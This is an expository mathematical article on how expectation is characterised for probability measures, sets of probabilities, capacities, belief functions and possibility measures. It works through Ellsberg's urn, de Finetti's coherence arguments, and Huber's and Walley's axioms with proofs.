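# Characterising expectation for probability measures, sets of probabilities, belief functions and possibility measures

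## Gambles, measures of uncertainty, and what a characterisation must show

In probability theory, the expectation of an uncertain payoff is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. A ticket that pays 6 euros with probability 1/3 and nothing otherwise has an expectation of 2 euros. Expectation obeys four rules: the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, rescaling a payoff rescales its expectation by the same factor, the expectation of a sure payoff is the payoff itself, and a payoff that is at least as high as another in every case has at least as high an expectation. These rules characterise expectation, because any function from payoffs to numbers that obeys them is the expectation under exactly one probability measure.

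Statisticians, economists and computer scientists also use other representations of uncertainty, including sets of probability measures, capacities, belief functions and possibility measures. Each has its own notion of expectation, which violates at least one of the rules above. Characterising expectation for a representation means finding exactly which rules replace those above.

### Worlds, events and gambles

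Let W be a finite set of worlds, which are mutually exclusive possibilities, exactly one of which is actual. An event is a set of worlds. A gamble X assigns a real-number payoff X(w) to each world w. The person facing the gamble values payoffs linearly, so twice the units are worth twice as much and risk aversion plays no part. Gambles add and rescale world by world, so aX + b pays aX(w) + b in world w. We write X ≤ Y when X pays at most as much as Y in every world. The indicator of an event A, written 1_A, is the gamble that pays 1 in the worlds of A and 0 elsewhere. It is a bet on A for a stake of one unit, so a theory of gambles also covers events.

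An expectation function E assigns a number to every gamble, and it need not be linear. These numbers can be read as prices, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* describes two versions of this reading. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti assumed that a person who is unwilling to buy a gamble at some price must be happy to sell it at that price, so each gamble has a single fair price. The statistician C. A. B. Smith dropped this assumption in 1961. Smith's bettor has a highest buying price and a lowest selling price, and may decline to trade in between. If E(X) is the highest buying price, the lowest selling price is −E(−X), because selling X is the same as buying −X. The two prices are equal when E is linear, and a gap between them is a first sign that E does not come from a single probability measure.

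### An urn with an unknown composition

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, so there are three worlds: red, black and yellow. The urn comes from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961), which discusses situations where many reasonable people choose deliberately and consistently, yet no assignment of probabilities fits their choices. A person chooses between betting on red and betting on black, and separately between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "black or yellow", always for the same prize. *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (Vicig and Seidenfeld, 2011) reports that across many audiences the most common choices are red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second. No single probability measure supports both choices, because preferring red to black requires a probability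 below 1/3 for black, and hence above 1/3 for yellow, which makes "red or yellow" the better bet.

A set of measures fares better. Write a probability measure on the urn as a triple of weights for red, black and yellow. The known facts leave the measures (1/3, t, 2/3 − t), with t anywhere from 0 to 2/3. The least and greatest probabilities that this set gives each event are:

| Event | Lower probability | Upper probability |
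|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black | 0 | 2/3 |
| yellow | 0 | 2/3 |
| red or black | 1/3 | 1 |
| red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A person who ranks bets by lower probability prefers red to black (1/3 against 0) and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" (2/3 against 1/3), which is the common pattern of choices. This decision rule is an addition to the set of probabilities and does not follow from the set alone, because some measures in the set give black a higher probability than red.

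Differences between representations of uncertainty show up more clearly in gambles with several payoffs than in bets on events, which pay only 0 or 1. Let X = (3, 6, 0) and Y = (3, 0, 6), with payoffs in the order red, black, yellow. Together, X and Y pay 6 whatever the colour.

### Five representations of uncertainty

A *probability measure* μ gives each world a non-negative weight, and the weights sum to 1. The probability of an event is the total weight of its worlds. The expectation of a gamble is E(X) = Σ μ(w)X(w), summed over all worlds. Under the measure (1/3, t, 2/3 − t), X has expectation 1 + 6t and Y has expectation 5 − 6t, so the two expectations add up to 6 for every t.

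A *set of probability measures* gives a gamble one expected value for each measure in the set. The lower and upper expectations are the least and greatest of these values (or the infimum and supremum, if the set does not attain them). In the urn example, X and Y both have lower expectation 1 and upper expectation 5. A real urn of 90 balls has only 61 possible compositions, with t a multiple of 1/90. Letting t take every value from 0 to 2/3 does not change the lower and upper expectations, because the expected value of any gamble is linear in t and so has its extremes at t = 0 and t = 2/3.

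A *capacity* v is a set function with v(∅) = 0 and v(W) = 1 that never decreases as the event grows. It need not be additive. Both columns of the table are capacities once we assign 1 to W and 0 to the empty event. The *core* of a capacity is the set of probability measures that give every event at least the capacity's value. For the lower column, the core is the urn's set of measures. For the upper column it is empty, because no probability measure can give at least 1/3 to red and at least 2/3 to each of the other colours. A capacity is *2-monotone* if v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≥ v(A) + v(B) for all events A and B. The Choquet integral defines an expectation from a capacity. It starts with a gamble's lowest payoff and adds each further step in payoff, multiplied by the capacity of the event that the payoff exceeds the previous level.

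*Belief functions* are capacities that satisfy an inequality like the 2-monotone one for every number of events. For three events it reads

Bel(A ∪ B ∪ C) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B) + Bel(C) − Bel(A ∩ B) − Bel(A ∩ C) − Bel(B ∩ C) + Bel(A ∩ B ∩ C),

and for n events the right-hand side goes on adding and subtracting in the same way up to the intersection of all n. A probability measure satisfies each of these with equality, which is the familiar inclusion-exclusion formula. There is a more concrete description. A *mass function* m puts non-negative weights, summing to 1, on non-empty events instead of on worlds, and Bel(A) is the total mass of the events contained in A. The urn's mass function puts 1/3 on {red} and 2/3 on {black, yellow}, and the resulting belief function is the lower column of the table. The mass on {black, yellow} belongs to the pair, and nothing in the evidence divides it. This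 is the construction that Dempster (1967), in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, introduced: an ordinary probability measure on one space (here "red" and "not red") passes through a mapping that sends each point to a set of possibilities. The dual of a belief function is its *plausibility function*, Plaus(A) = 1 − Bel(not A), which on the urn is the upper column.

A *possibility measure* replaces addition with a maximum, so Poss(A ∪ B) is the larger of Poss(A) and Poss(B). It also satisfies Poss(∅) = 0 and Poss(W) = 1. It is therefore determined by its values on single worlds, at least one of which must have possibility 1. If black has possibility 1, red 1/2 and yellow 1/4, then "red or yellow" has possibility 1/2. Every possibility measure is a plausibility function, but some plausibility functions are not possibility measures. In the urn example, the upper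 probabilities of red and black are 1/3 and 2/3, but "red or black" has upper probability 1 rather than the maximum of the two, 2/3.

### Origins

De Finetti, whose writings on probability begin in 1926, made the price of a gamble the basic notion, under the name *prevision*, and treated probability as the special case of a prevision for an indicator. He did not favour intervals of prices. Vicig and Seidenfeld recount that, in a 1962 paper with L. J. Savage, he compared them to knowing only the longest and shortest sides of a triangle, whose area is definite even though the information needed to find it is lacking. Non-additive set functions came from separate work, Choquet's *Theory of capacities* (1954), a monograph that stayed virtually unknown for years. Glenn Shafer developed Dempster's upper and lower probabilities into the theory of belief functions in a 1976 book, and he discusses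 its unexpected success in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016). Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) built a general theory of one-sided prices on the work of de Finetti, Smith and Peter Williams. Peter Huber, who worked on statistical methods that tolerate errors in the assumed distribution, characterised the expectations of sets of measures in 1981. Schmeidler did the same for capacities in *Integral representation without additivity* (1986). In a 2002 conference paper, *Reasoning about Expectation*, Halpern and Pucella found "surprisingly little work" on the remaining cases, belief functions and possibility measures, and characterised expectation for both. The 2007 journal version, *Characterizing and Reasoning about Probabilistic and Non-Probabilistic Expectation*, gives a simpler characterisation for belief functions.

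### What a characterisation must show

A characterisation is a list of properties that together hold for every expectation function of one kind and for no other function. The properties should concern only E and gambles. The property "E is the expectation of some belief function" holds for exactly the right functions, but it is useless as a test because it also refers to belief functions.

Three properties recur. E is *monotone* if X ≤ Y implies E(X) ≤ E(Y). It has *positive affine homogeneity* if E(aX + b) = aE(X) + b for every a ≥ 0 and every constant b. It is *superadditive* if E(X + Y) ≥ E(X) + E(Y), and *subadditive* if the inequality is reversed. The expectation function of every belief function is monotone, positively affinely homogeneous and superadditive. These three properties do not characterise belief functions, because the lower expectation of any set of probability measures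 also has them, and some of those sets correspond to no belief function. A characterisation must also show that no other functions have the listed properties, which is usually harder than showing that the properties hold.

The proof that Halpern and Pucella give for probability measures follows a pattern that serves, with changes, for the other representations as well:

1. Define E from the measure, and read off its properties.
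2. Forget the measure. Take any function E that has those properties, set v(A) = E(1_A) for every event A, and show that v is a measure of the right kind.
3. Write each gamble as a combination of indicators, and use only the listed properties to show that E(X) equals the expectation that v yields.
4. Settle uniqueness. Two measures that differ on some event A yield expectation functions that differ on 1_A.

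A list of this sort shows which rules of calculation are lost when the representation changes. Someone who has a probability measure can value X and Y separately and add the results. Someone who has only the urn's set of measures, and values gambles by lower expectation, gets 1 + 1 = 2 by adding, although X and Y together pay 6 for certain, so the sum is only a lower bound. With the Choquet integral, addition is exact for *comonotonic* gambles, meaning that there are no two worlds where one gamble pays strictly more in the first and the other pays strictly more in the second. X and Y are not comonotonic, since X pays more on black than on yellow and Y pays less on black than on yellow.

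Conversely, anyone who insists on additivity for all gambles, along with the other rules on the list, is committed to probability measures. Halpern and Pucella don't say which representation is right, but they point out that the well-known arguments for probability as the only rational choice, from Ramsey and de Finetti to Cox and Savage, rest on assumptions, perhaps the most controversial being that a single number can completely describe the uncertainty of an event.

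The third step requires most of the work in these proofs, because a gamble can be written as a combination of indicators in more than one way. X is 3 times the indicator of red plus 6 times the indicator of black. It is also 3 times the indicator of "red or black" plus 3 times the indicator of black. The choice makes no difference for an additive E, but it can matter a great deal for the urn's lower expectation. Splitting the constant gamble 6 into its three colours gives values that add up to 6 × (1/3 + 0 + 0) = 2, although the gamble's lower expectation is 6. The second way of writing X uses nested events, whose indicators are comonotonic, so it also works for capacities, belief functions and possibility measures.

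The recipe runs into two problems with sets of probability measures. First, the values of a lower expectation on indicators do not in general determine its values on other gambles, so the third step needs a different argument. Second, uniqueness fails, at least in its simple form, because different sets can have the same lower expectation. In the urn example, the set containing only the two extreme compositions, one without black balls and one without yellow, gives every gamble the same lower expectation as the set containing the whole range of t.

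## Probability: recovering the measure from a linear, monotone expectation

Neither problem arises for a single probability measure. Its values on events fix its expectation for every gamble, and no two measures share an expectation function, so the four-step recipe works without changes. The details still matter for the other representations, which all keep monotonicity and the value of constants but weaken additivity.

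### Two ways to compute an expectation

The usual definition adds up worlds: E_μ(X) = Σ μ(w)X(w). A second definition adds up payoffs:

E_μ(X) = Σ x·μ(X = x),

where x runs over the values that X takes, and "X = x" is the event that X pays x. Suppose the urn turns out to hold 30 red, 45 black and 15 yellow balls, so that the weights are (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), and consider the gamble (6, 0, 6). The first formula gives 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. The second gives 6 times the probability of "red or yellow", which is 6 × 1/2 = 3. They always agree, because the worlds in which X pays x contribute x times the sum of their weights, and that sum is μ(X = x).

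The second formula requires less information. Halpern and Pucella use it when μ is defined only on an *algebra* of events, a collection that contains W, the complement of each of its events and the union of any two. In the original urn, with its unknown composition, we know the probability of red and of "black or yellow" but not of black alone. This is enough to calculate the expectation of the gamble (3, 1, 1), which is 3 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 5/3, but not that of (3, 6, 0). The theorem below also holds, with the same proof, when E is defined only on gambles whose payoff events all lie in the algebra, such as (3, 1, 1).

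### The theorem and its proof

Let E be a function from gambles to real numbers. Then E is the expectation function of a probability measure if and only if it has three properties:

- E is additive: E(X + Y) = E(X) + E(Y).
- E is affinely homogeneous: E(aX + b) = aE(X) + b for all real numbers a and b.
- E is monotone: if X ≤ Y, then E(X) ≤ E(Y).

The measure is unique. Affine homogeneity differs from the positive version in the previous section by allowing negative a. In particular, E(−X) = −E(X).

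One direction of the characterisation is easy to prove. Expectation under a probability measure is a weighted sum, which is additive for any weights. It is affinely homogeneous because the weights sum to 1, and monotone because none of them is negative.

For the other direction, take any E with the three properties and set μ(U) = E(1_U) for every event U.

1. The indicator of W is the constant gamble 1, and the indicator of the empty event is the constant gamble 0. Affine homogeneity with a = 0 gives every constant its own value, so μ(W) = 1 and μ(∅) = 0.
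2. Every indicator lies between the constants 0 and 1. By monotonicity, 0 ≤ μ(U) ≤ 1.
3. If U and V have no world in common, then 1_{U∪V} = 1_U + 1_V. By additivity, μ(U ∪ V) = μ(U) + μ(V). So μ is a probability measure.
4. Any gamble X is the sum, over its payoffs x, of x times the indicator of "X = x". Additivity splits E(X) into the corresponding terms, and affine homogeneity with b = 0 takes the factor x out of each. The result is E(X) = Σ x·μ(X = x), which is E_μ(X).
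5. If some measure ν also yields E, then ν(U) = E(1_U) = μ(U) for every event U, so ν = μ.

The proof uses monotonicity only in the second step, and only for indicators. An additive, affinely homogeneous E is therefore monotone on all gambles if it gives no single-world indicator a negative value.

The proof also shows that a few values of a linear E determine the rest. With three worlds, two well-chosen values are enough. If E(1, 0, 0) = 1/3 and E(3, 6, 0) = 4, then red contributes 1 to the second value and black must contribute the other 3, so black has probability 1/2 and the measure is (1/3, 1/2, 1/6).

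### What goes wrong without each hypothesis

On three worlds, the weights (2, −1, 0) define a function E(X) equal to twice the first payoff minus the second. E is additive, and it is affinely homogeneous because the weights sum to 1. But it is not monotone, since it assigns −1 to the gamble (0, 1, 0), which can never lose anything. The second step of the proof therefore fails, and the resulting "probabilities" are 2, −1 and 0.

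The function F = 2E_μ is additive and monotone and satisfies F(aX) = aF(X), but it is not an expectation, because it assigns a sure euro the value F(1) = 2. In general, if F has these three properties, then F(1) is some number λ ≥ 0. When λ is positive, dividing F by it gives the expectation function of a probability measure. When λ is 0, F is 0 everywhere, because every gamble lies between two constants. De Cooman, Troffaes and Miranda (2008), in *n-Monotone Exact Functionals*, prove the analogous result for functionals that are only superadditive, which without normalisation are coherent lower previsions times a non-negative constant.

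Without additivity, a monotone functional need not be the expectation of a probability measure. For example, let E(X) be the median of the three payoffs. Raising payoffs never lowers the median, and E(aX + b) = aE(X) + b, even for negative a. But (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both have median 0, while their sum (1, 1, 0) has median 1. The set function that the median induces gives 0 to each single world and 1 to each pair, so it is a capacity but not a probability measure. The same two gambles show that the median is not the upper expectation of any set of measures, since upper expectations are subadditive. It is not a lower expectation either, since lower expectations are superadditive, and (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) each have median 1 but their sum (2, 1, 1) also has median 1.

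### Scaling follows from the other properties

The theorem assumes more than it needs. Additivity, monotonicity and the single equation E(1) = 1 already imply affine homogeneity.

Additivity gives E(0) = E(0) + E(0), so E(0) = 0, and then E(−X) = −E(X) because X and −X add up to 0. Adding n copies of X gives E(nX) = nE(X), and replacing X with X/n gives E(X/n) = E(X)/n. Therefore E(qX) = qE(X) for every rational q.

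For a real factor a, suppose first that X is nowhere negative, and choose rational numbers q ≤ a ≤ r. Then qX ≤ aX ≤ rX, and monotonicity gives

qE(X) ≤ E(aX) ≤ rE(X).

As q and r approach a, the only possible value for E(aX) is aE(X). Any other gamble is a difference of two non-negative ones, so additivity extends the result to it. A constant b is b times the gamble 1, so E(b) = b, and affine homogeneity follows.

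The squeeze depends on monotonicity. With the axiom of choice, one can construct an additive function on the real numbers that sends 1 to 1 and √2 to 0. This function preserves multiplication by every rational number but not by √2. A similar gap between rational and real amounts appears in arguments about bets. Weiss (2026), in *Redesigning quantum theory*, prices a ticket that pays p/q dollars by comparing bundles of smaller tickets, then extends the result to real amounts through an "idealization of continuity", which monotonicity makes unnecessary.

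The three counterexamples still apply to the shorter list, since each violates exactly one of additivity, monotonicity and E(1) = 1. An even shorter list contains only additivity and the requirement that E(X) is at least the lowest payoff of X. Applying this inequality to the constants b and −b gives E(b) = b, and applying it to Y − X when X ≤ Y gives monotonicity.

### Fair prices that rule out a sure loss

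De Finetti gave a reason why an expectation should obey the three properties. His argument starts from previsions, the prices of gambles, and only then reaches probabilities, which reverses the textbook order. Cifarelli and Regazzini (1996), in *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics*, find an early hint of the idea in a course he gave in 1930, the first full attempt in 1949 and the exhaustive treatment in his *Teoria delle probabilità* of 1970. In their view, the main practical difference is that a person can assess an expectation without first assessing a probability distribution.

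*The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions* (2023) traces de Finetti's older theorem for events to 1931. The theorem states that a bookmaker's prices for bets on events allow no sure gain exactly when the prices satisfy the axioms of probability.

The set-up for gambles is as follows. A person names a price P(X) for each gamble X and must then accept any bet with gain c(X − P(X)), where an opponent chooses the number c. A positive c makes the person buy c units at the named price, and a negative c makes the person sell. The opponent may combine finitely many such bets. The prices are *coherent* if no combination makes the person lose in every world. In symbols, for all gambles X₁, …, Xₙ and all stakes c₁, …, cₙ, the total gain

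c₁(X₁ − P(X₁)) + … + cₙ(Xₙ − P(Xₙ))

is at least 0 in some world.

Suppose someone prices the urn gambles X = (3, 6, 0) and Y = (3, 0, 6) at 2.50 each. The opponent can buy both for 5 and collect 6 whatever colour is drawn. If the prices were 3.50 each, the opponent could sell both for 7 and pay out only 6. The person avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to 6.

Weiss gives the general argument, which works the same way. Suppose the person buys X + Y and sells X and Y separately. The payoffs cancel, and the gain is P(X) + P(Y) − P(X + Y) in every world. If this is negative, the person has a sure loss, and if it is positive, the opponent can cause one by reversing all three trades. It must therefore be 0, so P is additive. Buying aX and selling a units of X gives P(aX) = aP(X) by the same reasoning, directly for every real a, since the opponent may choose any real stake. A constant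 b must have price b, or one side of the trade loses for certain. If X ≤ Y but P(X) > P(Y), then buying X and selling Y loses at least P(X) − P(Y) in every world, so coherence also requires monotonicity.

Conversely, prices that are expectations under a probability measure μ are always coherent. Each term cᵢ(Xᵢ − P(Xᵢ)) has expectation 0 under μ, so the total does too. A gain that is negative in every world cannot have expectation 0. Someone who prices by the median is easy to exploit, because the gambles (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) each have price 0, and an opponent who takes all three pays nothing and collects 1 in every world.

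*The Fundamental Theorems of Prevision and Asset Pricing* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2006) states the result for any collection of gambles, so the person need not price every gamble. The prices are coherent exactly when some linear functional on the combinations of those gambles matches the prices, gives the constant 1 the value 1, and gives no non-negative gamble a negative value. With finitely many worlds, this means that at least one probability measure fits the prices. Often many do, as when a price of 1/3 for a bet on red fits every composition of the urn.

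Coherence allows probability 0 for a world that might be actual. Suppose a gamble pays 0 in one world and 1 in another, and its price is 0. Schervish and colleagues point out that this price is coherent, since the seller breaks even in the first world. But the buyer cannot lose and may win, which finance calls an *arbitrage*. A ban on arbitrage therefore rules out this price, if every non-empty event counts as possible. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) presents de Finetti's theorem and the fundamental theorem of asset pricing as the same theorem, with one vector that a reader can take either as previsions or as market prices for payoffs in each state. The two theorems do share their algebra, but the usual no-arbitrage condition is stronger than coherence.

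Wheeler's *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability* describes a second argument by de Finetti, which involves no opponent. A person who names p for an event receives a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not, and penalties for different events add up. Naming 0.5 for an event and 0.7 for its complement gives a total penalty of 0.74 if the event happens and 0.34 if it doesn't. Naming 0.4 and 0.6 instead reduces these totals to 0.72 and 0.32, so the first pair is dominated. Numbers are undominated in this sense exactly when they are probabilities, so the two criteria allow the same previsions.

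### One price for buying and for selling

Critics accept that nobody should take a sure loss, but they reject the rule that a person must name a single price and be willing to either buy or sell at it. Wheeler stresses that de Finetti's argument depends on this rule. Both combinations in the proof of additivity include a sale as well as a purchase, so an opponent cannot impose either of them on someone who has only agreed to buy. Someone who prices the urn gambles by lower and upper expectation, buying each for at most 1 and selling neither for less than 5, therefore avoids a sure loss.

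De Cooman and colleagues state that a coherent lower prevision P on all gambles is a linear prevision if and only if P(−X) = −P(X) for every gamble X, meaning that buying and selling prices coincide. Superadditivity gives P(X + Y) ≥ P(X) + P(Y). Applying it to −X and −Y and using the equality to remove the minus signs gives the opposite inequality, so P is additive. Equal prices alone do not imply additivity, since the median has them and is not additive.

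The equivalence also requires a large enough set of gambles. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* shows that, on a restricted set, prices can be coherent both as buying prices and as selling prices without forming a linear prevision. Each coherence test allows only one gamble on the opposite side of the trade, whereas de Finetti's opponent can combine any number of purchases and sales.

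The defenders first reply that the betting scheme describes an idealised person. Vicig and Seidenfeld report that de Finetti and Savage conceded in 1962 that nobody would really accept all the required bets. On this view, intervals of indecision exist in practice only because real people have not thought the problem through. In 1931 de Finetti had already compared the situation to physics, where measured lengths are rough but the theory still works with exact ones. He also thought that intervals lead to weak conclusions. If the probability that a doctor comes is between 0.80 and 0.95, and the probability that the doctor then heals the patient is between 0.25 and 0.40, the probability of both is only known to lie between 0.20 and 0.38.

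A second reply, from the same 1962 paper, is meant to show that using intervals costs money. A vendor offers 100 tickets that each pay 100 euros if an event A happens, at prices of 1, 2, … up to 100 euros, and another 100 tickets on "not A" at the same prices. Someone with P(A) = 0.63 buys the 63 cheapest tickets on A and the 37 cheapest on "not A", and gains 3,581 euros if A happens and 981 if it does not. According to de Finetti and Savage, someone with a lower probability of 0.53 and an upper probability of 0.73 buys only the 53 cheapest tickets on A and the 27 cheapest on "not A", and gains 3,491 or 891 euros. The person with a single probability therefore gains 90 euros more in either case.

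Vicig and Seidenfeld answer that the example relies on a bad decision rule. It has the second person compare each ticket separately with buying nothing, which is valid for a single probability measure but not for a set of them. The arithmetic supports them. The 20 extra tickets form ten pairs, one on A and one on "not A", and each pair pays 100 euros for certain. Together they cost 910 euros and return 1,000, so a person with the interval [0.53, 0.73] who considers the whole package can see a sure profit of 90 euros. The example therefore shows that valuing tickets one by one can miss a sure profit when expectation is not additive, but it does not settle whether a person should have one price or two.

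The first reply is harder to settle because it depends on what an interval means. The philosopher Isaac Levi distinguished *imprecise* probabilities, where a person is committed to an exact number but has yet to work it out, from *indeterminate* ones, where there is no such commitment. Vicig and Seidenfeld note that if the urn's intervals are imprecise, the common pattern of choices in Ellsberg's example is still a mistake. A person can defend those choices by appeal to lower expectations if the intervals are indeterminate. De Finetti is usually read as accepting only imprecise probabilities. *De Finetti and Savage on the normative relevance of imprecise reasoning* argues instead that he and Savage both allowed that an interval of initial probabilities may sometimes have normative force, and so left some room for indeterminate probabilities.

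## Sets of probability measures and Walley's lower previsions

The mathematics of two prices is the same whether an interval comes from unfinished thinking or from a real lack of commitment. Let M be a non-empty set of probability measures, and write E(X) and Ē(X) for the lower and upper expectations of a gamble X, the infimum and supremum of E_μ(X) over the measures μ in M. Either one determines the other, because

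Ē(X) = −E(−X).

Changing the sign of every payoff reverses the order of the expected values, so a measure that gives X its highest expected value gives −X its lowest.

For a gamble that pays r on red, b on black and y on yellow, the urn's set of measures gives

E(r, b, y) = r/3 + (2/3)·min(b, y),

since in the least favourable composition all sixty unknown balls have the worse-paying colour. The formula gives X = (3, 6, 0) the value 1 and −X = (−3, −6, 0) the value −5, so the upper expectation of X is 5.

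The lower expectations of X and Y = (3, 0, 6) add up to 2 instead of 6 because X does worst in the urn without black balls and Y does worst in the urn without yellow ones, and no urn of this kind lacks both. An inequality survives. Under any μ in M, the expected value of X + Y is E_μ(X) + E_μ(Y), which is at least E(X) + E(Y). The infimum over M is then at least E(X) + E(Y) too, so E is superadditive. Applying this to the gambles X + Y and −Y gives a bound from the other side:

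E(X) + E(Y) ≤ E(X + Y) ≤ E(X) + Ē(Y).

For the two urn gambles, this reads 2 ≤ 6 ≤ 6.

### Two equivalent lists of properties

Halpern and Pucella credit Huber with the theorem that a function E on gambles is the lower expectation of some set of probability measures if and only if it is superadditive, positively affinely homogeneous and monotone. Upper expectations have the same characterisation with "subadditive" in place of "superadditive".

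Walley's list is shorter:

- E(X) is at least the lowest payoff of X (the infimum, if there are infinitely many worlds).
- E(aX) = aE(X) for every a > 0.
- E(X + Y) ≥ E(X) + E(Y).

Huber's properties imply Walley's. Since X is never less than the constant min X, monotonicity gives E(X) ≥ E(min X) = min X, and Walley's other two axioms are among Huber's properties. The proof of the converse takes four steps.

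1. Doubling the gamble 0 leaves it unchanged, so E(0) = 2E(0), and hence E(0) = 0.
2. For a constant b, the first axiom gives E(b) ≥ b and E(−b) ≥ −b. Superadditivity gives E(b) + E(−b) ≤ E(0) = 0, so E(b) ≤ −E(−b) ≤ b. Therefore E(b) = b.
3. Superadditivity gives E(X + b) ≥ E(X) + b. Applied to X + b and −b, it gives E(X) ≥ E(X + b) − b. So E(X + b) = E(X) + b, and with scaling this is positive affine homogeneity.
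4. If X ≤ Y, then Y − X never pays less than 0, so E(Y) ≥ E(X) + E(Y − X) ≥ E(X).

The scaling axiom must exclude negative factors, because scaling by −1 would give E(−X) = −E(X), which would make the lower and upper expectations equal and E linear. The axioms must also include superadditivity, because the highest payoff satisfies the other two axioms but is not a lower expectation.

### Constructing the set of measures

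The proof here uses geometry because E cannot be rebuilt from its values on indicators, which was the third step of the recipe for a single measure. With n worlds, a gamble X is a point in n-dimensional space, and its expectation under μ is the scalar product μ·X.

Suppose E satisfies Walley's axioms, and let D be the set of gambles Z with E(Z) ≥ 0. D is a convex cone, because adding two members of D, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another member. It contains every gamble that never pays less than 0. It is also closed, because monotonicity and step 3 imply that if two gambles differ by at most ε in every world, their values under E also differ by at most ε.

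For any gamble X and any number c greater than E(X), the gamble X − c has the value E(X) − c, which is negative, so X − c lies outside D.

1. Let Z₀ be the point of D nearest to X − c, and let p = Z₀ − (X − c). Since X − c is outside D, p is not zero.
2. For any Z in D and any s > 0, the point Z₀ + sZ is also in D, so it is no nearer to X − c than Z₀ is. Its squared distance exceeds that of Z₀ by 2s(p·Z) + s²(Z·Z). This can be non-negative for every small s only if p·Z ≥ 0.
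3. Multiplying Z₀ by a factor slightly above or below 1 gives points that are also in D, which by the same reasoning forces p·Z₀ = 0. Hence p·(X − c) = p·(Z₀ − p) = −p·p, which is negative.
4. D contains the indicator of each single world, so by step 2 no coordinate of p is negative. Dividing p by the sum of its coordinates gives a probability measure μ, and step 3 becomes E_μ(X) < c.
5. For any gamble Z, the gamble Z − E(Z) has the value 0 and lies in D. By step 2, E_μ(Z) ≥ E(Z).

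So some measure μ satisfies E_μ(Y) ≥ E(Y) for every gamble Y, and E_μ(X) < c. Since c can be as close to E(X) as we like, E(X) is the infimum of E_μ(X) over all measures that satisfy step 5, which proves the theorem.

For the urn, let X = (3, 6, 0) and c = 2, so that X − c = (1, 4, −2). D consists of the gambles with r + 2b ≥ 0 and r + 2y ≥ 0, and the point of D nearest to X − c is (1.6, 4, −0.8). Subtracting X − c from this point gives p = (0.6, 0, 1.2), and dividing p by 1.8 gives (1/3, 0, 2/3). This is the probability measure for an urn with no black balls, under which X has expectation 1.

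Steps 1 to 3 separate a point from a convex set by a plane. *Reverse Data-Processing Theorems and Computational Second Laws* (2016) proves this separation result for closed and bounded convex sets, using the same nearest-point idea. *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing, Formalized in Lean 4* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof of the representation for *coherent risk measures*, which assign a single number to a possible loss in finance. Such a measure is the upper expectation of the loss. The formal proof takes the same approach, separating a point from the cone of acceptable positions, normalising the result to a probability vector and taking a limit.

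### Which sets have the same lower expectation

Unlike the measure in a linear expectation, the set in a lower expectation is not unique, as the urn showed. One of the sets that yield a given E contains all the others. This set, written M(E), consists of every measure μ with E_μ(Z) ≥ E(Z) for all gambles Z. It is convex because mixtures of measures that satisfy these inequalities also satisfy them, and closed because limits do too.

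M(E) is the only closed convex set that yields E. Suppose C is closed and convex and yields E, and take any measure ν outside C. By the separation theorem, there is a gamble Z whose expectation under ν is smaller, by some fixed margin, than its expectation under any member of C. Then E_ν(Z) < E(Z), so ν is not in M(E) either. Hence C = M(E). Lower expectations therefore correspond one to one with non-empty closed convex sets of measures. *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) calls this result the Lower Envelope Theorem.

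Levi called a person's set of probability measures a *credal set*. Recent mathematical work, such as *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* by Caprio, Chen and colleagues (revised 2026), reserves the term for non-empty closed convex sets. Convexity helps with computation. Škulj (2025) notes in *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* that linear programming can efficiently find a lower expectation over a credal set. If the set has finitely many corners, checking those is enough to find it.

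Miranda remarks that convexity is not really an issue, because a set and its convex hull represent the same dispositions to buy and sell. They do give the same prices, but a set can also express a judgement that two events are independent, which a lower expectation cannot. This can be shown with an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), originally about averaging two people's opinions. Events A and B are independent under each of two measures, with probability 1/3 each under the first and 2/3 each under the second. The equal mixture of the two measures gives each event probability 1/2, but gives "A and B" probability 5/18 instead of 1/4. Someone whose set contains only the two original measures is therefore sure that the events are independent, while the convex hull has the same lower expectation but includes measures under which they are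 not.

### Lower expectations as buying prices

Walley began with prices instead of measures. A lower prevision P gives each gamble X in some collection the supremum of the prices at which a person is disposed to buy it. The person will pay any price below P(X), but may or may not pay P(X) itself. As before, the infimum selling price of X is −P(−X), because, in the terms of *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2008), buying X for t and selling −X for −t both mean accepting the gamble X − t.

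On this reading, Walley's axioms are rules for a buyer. The buyer will pay any price up to the amount a gamble is certain to return, the price per unit does not depend on the number of units, and a buyer who would buy X and Y separately would buy the pair for the sum of the two prices. None of the rules requires the buyer to sell a gamble at the price they would pay for it.

When the collection of priced gambles is small, the axioms don't apply directly, because a sum of priced gambles may have no price. Two conditions replace them. The first is that prices *avoid sure loss*, meaning that no combination of purchases loses in every world. This is de Finetti's condition without the negative stakes.

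Suppose someone would pay up to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 for one-unit bets on three mutually exclusive events. The three bets cost 1.2 together and at most one can win, so the buyer loses at least 0.2 whatever happens. These prices are only limits, but lowering each by a tiny amount still leaves a sure loss. No probability measure gives the three events probabilities at least as high as these prices, because the probabilities would add up to more than 1. De Cooman and colleagues state the general result that prices avoid sure loss if and only if some probability measure gives every priced gamble an expectation at least as high as its price.

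That condition is weak. *Convex Imprecise Previsions* observes that it allows a price below the lowest payoff and does not require monotonicity. For example, someone who will pay at most ten cents for a guaranteed euro cannot lose money, but that limit is unreasonably low.

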